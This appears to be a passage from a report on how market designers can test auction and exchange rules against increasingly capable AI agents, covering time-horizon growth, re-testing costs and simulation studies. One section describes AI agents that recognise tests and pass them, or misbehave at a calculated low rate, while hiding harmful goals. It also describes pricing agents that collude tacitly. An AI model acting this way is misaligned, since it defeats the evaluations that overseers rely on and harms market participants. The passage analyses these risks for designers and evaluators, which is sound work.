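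Private data may matter more. XTX stores an exabyte of data, a million times as much as a large home computer might hold. Such records can help a firm forecast how rivals will react to a new rule, instead of having to assume their reactions in a simulation. Regulators' surveillance covers the trading of every firm in the market, which no single firm's records do. Regulators could use this data to build realistic simulated participants, as long as they protected the firms' secrets. But neither side has records for a new market.

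A firm's own model also has no safety filters unless the firm adds them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, some requests to it went to a weaker model, so a designer without special access might get worse answers.

### How quickly a test goes out of date

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which are largely about software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had put the doubling time at 89 days, or seventeenfold a year. The two estimates use different tasks, so the longer doubling time doesn't show that progress has slowed. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on the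 January figures, put the pace before 2024 at about threefold a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

The table shows how much the length of tasks that participants' models can complete would grow over each period. The 17-month period is how long California's payment formula had been in force when JPMorgan began to exploit it.

| Time since the designer's last test | Tenfold growth a year | Threefold growth a year |
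|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times as long | 1.7 times as long |
| 17 months | 26 times as long | 5 times as long |
| 2 years | 100 times as long | 9 times as long |

A one-off auction may need to withstand only the first row. If the designer finishes testing six months before bidding closes, participants will have somewhat better models than the designer used, but extra search before launch might make up the difference. An auction that creates lasting rights is exposed for longer. DISH's partners planned to sell themselves to DISH five years after receiving their licences, so the resale rules had to hold for that long.

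If a market rule is meant to last a decade, no forecast of this kind will hold for the full decade. Even on the slower trend, the original test will be a poor guide to what participants can do by the third or fourth year.

Time horizons are an imperfect measure of the danger. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. METR's tasks also don't involve markets. But a 50% success rate is enough for a participant, who needs only one exploit, and too low for a designer, who must find every serious one.

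Cheaper search can also expose flaws that used to be too expensive to look for. Take the exploit worth $11 million to a participant, and suppose it is a hundred times harder to find, so that each unit of search has a 0.01% chance of success. A unit that costs $10,000 then has an expected return of only $1,100, so nobody looks. Once a unit costs less than $1,100, looking becomes profitable, even though the rule hasn't changed.

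### What re-testing would cost

Designers could respond by repeating the search as models improve. A designer who re-tested each time the time horizon doubled would run about 33 tests in ten years. If each test cost $250,000 in computing and staff time, testing one rulebook would cost about $8 million in total, which is little compared with what JPMorgan took from the California market in its first six months.

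This testing is harder to afford for an agency with many markets. To test the rulebooks of all 23 exchanges it oversees on the same schedule, the CFTC would need about 77 tests and $19 million a year. That is nearly 5% of the agency's budget request and more than the increase it requested for its data division. A trading firm would need to study only the one or two exchanges where it expected to profit.

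The CFTC could require exchanges to pay for the tests themselves, but an exchange earns fees from the trading that an exploit generates, so it might not search very hard. The CFTC would need to repeat at least some of the tests with its own staff.

Later tests should be cheaper than the first, because much of the work goes into building the simulator. Changes in the market can reduce that saving, because the designer has to update the simulated participants too when new firms or related markets appear. Somebody also has to fix the problems found in testing, and every amended rule needs a new test.

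A proof that honest bidding is a bidder's best strategy doesn't need to be redone as models improve, and neither does a cap on what a bidder can gain, like the FCC's limit on small-business discounts.

### Borrowing the participants' own agents

If participants bid through AI agents, a designer could in principle test the mechanism with the agents that will use it. This is already partly possible, because vendors sell bidding agents for advertising and online commerce, and a platform can buy the same product. The platform would still lack the customer's instructions, budget and values.

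Asking participants to hand over a finished agent would fill those gaps, but it would also reveal their types. A seller who learned from Clara's agent that she values a licence at $100 could set the reserve price just below that. Unless the designer guaranteed to use the agent only for testing, Clara would submit a different one.

In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025) studied whether such tests help even when the agent is genuine. In their example, a borrower's robot asks for a $100,000 loan that will earn a $40,000 profit. The robot can either share the profit equally or keep the lender's money. If the lender cannot test the robot, the borrower sends one that would keep the money, so the lender refuses the loan and both earn nothing.

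Now suppose the lender can pay $2,000 to learn exactly what the robot will do. In equilibrium, she tests it 80% of the time and otherwise lends without testing, and the borrower sends a thieving robot only 2% of the time. The lender earns $17,600 on average and the borrower earns $20,000. Both do better than they would without the test.

The benefit disappears if the robot decides at random and the test reveals only the odds. A borrower whose robot always cooperates could switch to one that cooperates 99% of the time, and a lender who had tested it would still lend. The borrower can keep lowering the rate to about 83%, where the lender breaks even on the loan but never recovers the $2,000 she paid for the test. Testing is then not worth the price, so she refuses the loan, as before. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues proved that tests of this kind don't help in any game where the robot sees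 the tester's move before acting.

Participants' agents see the published rules before they bid, so the result is a warning to designers, although the model has only one tester and one agent. In the paper's model, testing becomes worthwhile again if the lender can also lend in a safer, less profitable way and the robot can't tell which kind of loan it has received. The borrower then mostly sends a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time. A market could do something similar by admitting new agents under low trading limits that the agents can't see, though their owners might work out the limits from which orders went through.

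### Agents that recognise a test

An agent might also behave differently when it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes products built to do this. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. Some smartphones boost their performance during common benchmarks. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, then rejected them after a software update that HP had programmed to take effect several months later.

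Their main example is a coding assistant that its developer runs on 1,000 tests and then uses 10,000 times. Before testing, the developer thinks it 50% likely that the assistant has harmful goals. If an assistant with such goals misbehaved at random in 1% of cases, it would almost certainly fail at least one test, so passing all of them would cut that probability to less than 1 in 20,000. But if such an assistant can recognise tests, it will pass them all, and the probability stays at 50%.

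An agent that cannot recognise tests but knows they take place can still plan for them. With the same numbers, it does best by misbehaving in about one of every 1,000 cases. This gives it a 37% chance of passing every test. If it passes, it misbehaves about ten times in use. Passing would lower the developer's estimate of harm only from 50% to about 27%.

A market participant is better placed to do this than the coding assistant. The participant knows its agent will be tested because the designer asked for it. It can remove the profitable strategy from the submitted version, or have the agent wait for conditions that a test is unlikely to include, such as very high prices. It could also replace the agent after the test unless the designer could check that the same program was bidding. These tests are therefore more useful for finding accidental problems, such as agents that misread a rule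 or crash a market, than for finding strategies that a participant wants to keep secret.

Testing agents one at a time can also miss what they do together. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes agents that could read each other's source code before acting, which would let them cooperate in a single encounter where ordinary players would not. It also reviews experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. In an auction, the same abilities could let bidders hold prices down without exchanging messages, and a designer would see this only by running the agents against one another.

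Auctioneers often hold mock auctions so that bidders can practise with the software. Bidders have a strong reason to hide their strategies in these auctions, since trying out a profitable one would reveal it to the auctioneer while there was still time to change the rules. There seems to be no published evidence on whether they do.
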